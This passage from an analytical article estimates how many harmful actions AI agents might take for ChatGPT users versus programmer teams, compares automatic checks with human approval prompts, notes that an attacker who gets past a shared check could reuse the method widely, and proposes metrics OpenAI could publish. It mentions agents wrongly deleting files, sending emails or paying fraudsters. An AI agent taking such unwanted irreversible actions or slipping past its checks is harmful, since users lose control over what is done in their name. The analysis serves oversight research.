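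Together, the programmers would have one harmful action about every seven weeks, compared with nearly 600 a day for ChatGPT's users. But each ChatGPT user would be much safer than each programmer, because they use the agent so much less. At this rate, one user would go more than 50 years before a harmful action. OpenAI could truthfully tell customers that the risk to each of them was tiny and still have thousands of incidents a week to deal with.

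The number of harmful actions is proportional to p. If p were as high as the share that Auto-review refused, there would be about 29,000 harmful actions a week among ChatGPT's users and roughly one a week in the team. The choice of check matters nearly as much. At the miss rates from the study of paid testers, auto mode would let through about 2,600 of the 24,000 harmful actions, while people clicking through prompts would let through about 20,700. The case for automatic checks is therefore stronger with a mass audience, even though more harmful actions would still get through.

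The formula treats every harmful action alike, whether the agent overwrites a scratch file or pays a fraudster. It also applies an error rate from coding to email and shopping. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of actions by agents built on Claude were irreversible, but nearly half of that activity was software engineering, whereas an agent working for an office manager takes an irreversible action every time it sends an email.

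Failures also aren't independent, although the multiplication might suggest they are. Millions of people would share the same check, so an attacker who got past it could use the same method on all of them until OpenAI noticed. Having so many potential targets also gives attackers more reason to look for a way past the check. But OpenAI would see attacks on many accounts at once and could fix the check for everybody, which a team with its own rules couldn't do.

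### Evidence that would settle it

The published error rates for automatic checks come from Claude Code and Codex. To show that ChatGPT's wider audience also stays in control, OpenAI would need to publish how many unwanted actions its agents take per thousand tasks in ChatGPT Work and dots. Counting complaints wouldn't be enough, because people complain only about what they notice. OpenAI could ask a random sample of consenting users to review everything an agent did for them the previous week and report how many actions they would have stopped. It could also ask them to review the actions that automatic checks blocked and report how many they had wanted.

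The share of unwanted actions that users undo within a day would help show whether people notice mistakes in time. The share that nobody can undo would also be useful. If people restore most of the files an agent wrongly deletes but find out about wrongly sent emails a month later, OpenAI would know that emails need approval more than deletions do.

Those numbers help explain changes in interruption rates. When interruptions fall, the agent is probably getting better if unwanted actions fall too, but people have stopped paying attention if unwanted actions stay level. Anthropic's February study could report only interruptions, so its results fit both interpretations.

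These rates would have to be calculated separately for different kinds of user. Programmers and business customers use agents so much more than other people that an overall average would mostly describe them. The groups to watch are people in their first month, people on free plans and people who have never changed a default setting. Anthropic argued in February that developers should build systems for this kind of monitoring after release, and that it was too early for regulators to require approval of every action. OpenAI would already have most of the data, and Wu's group would be well placed to collect the rest.
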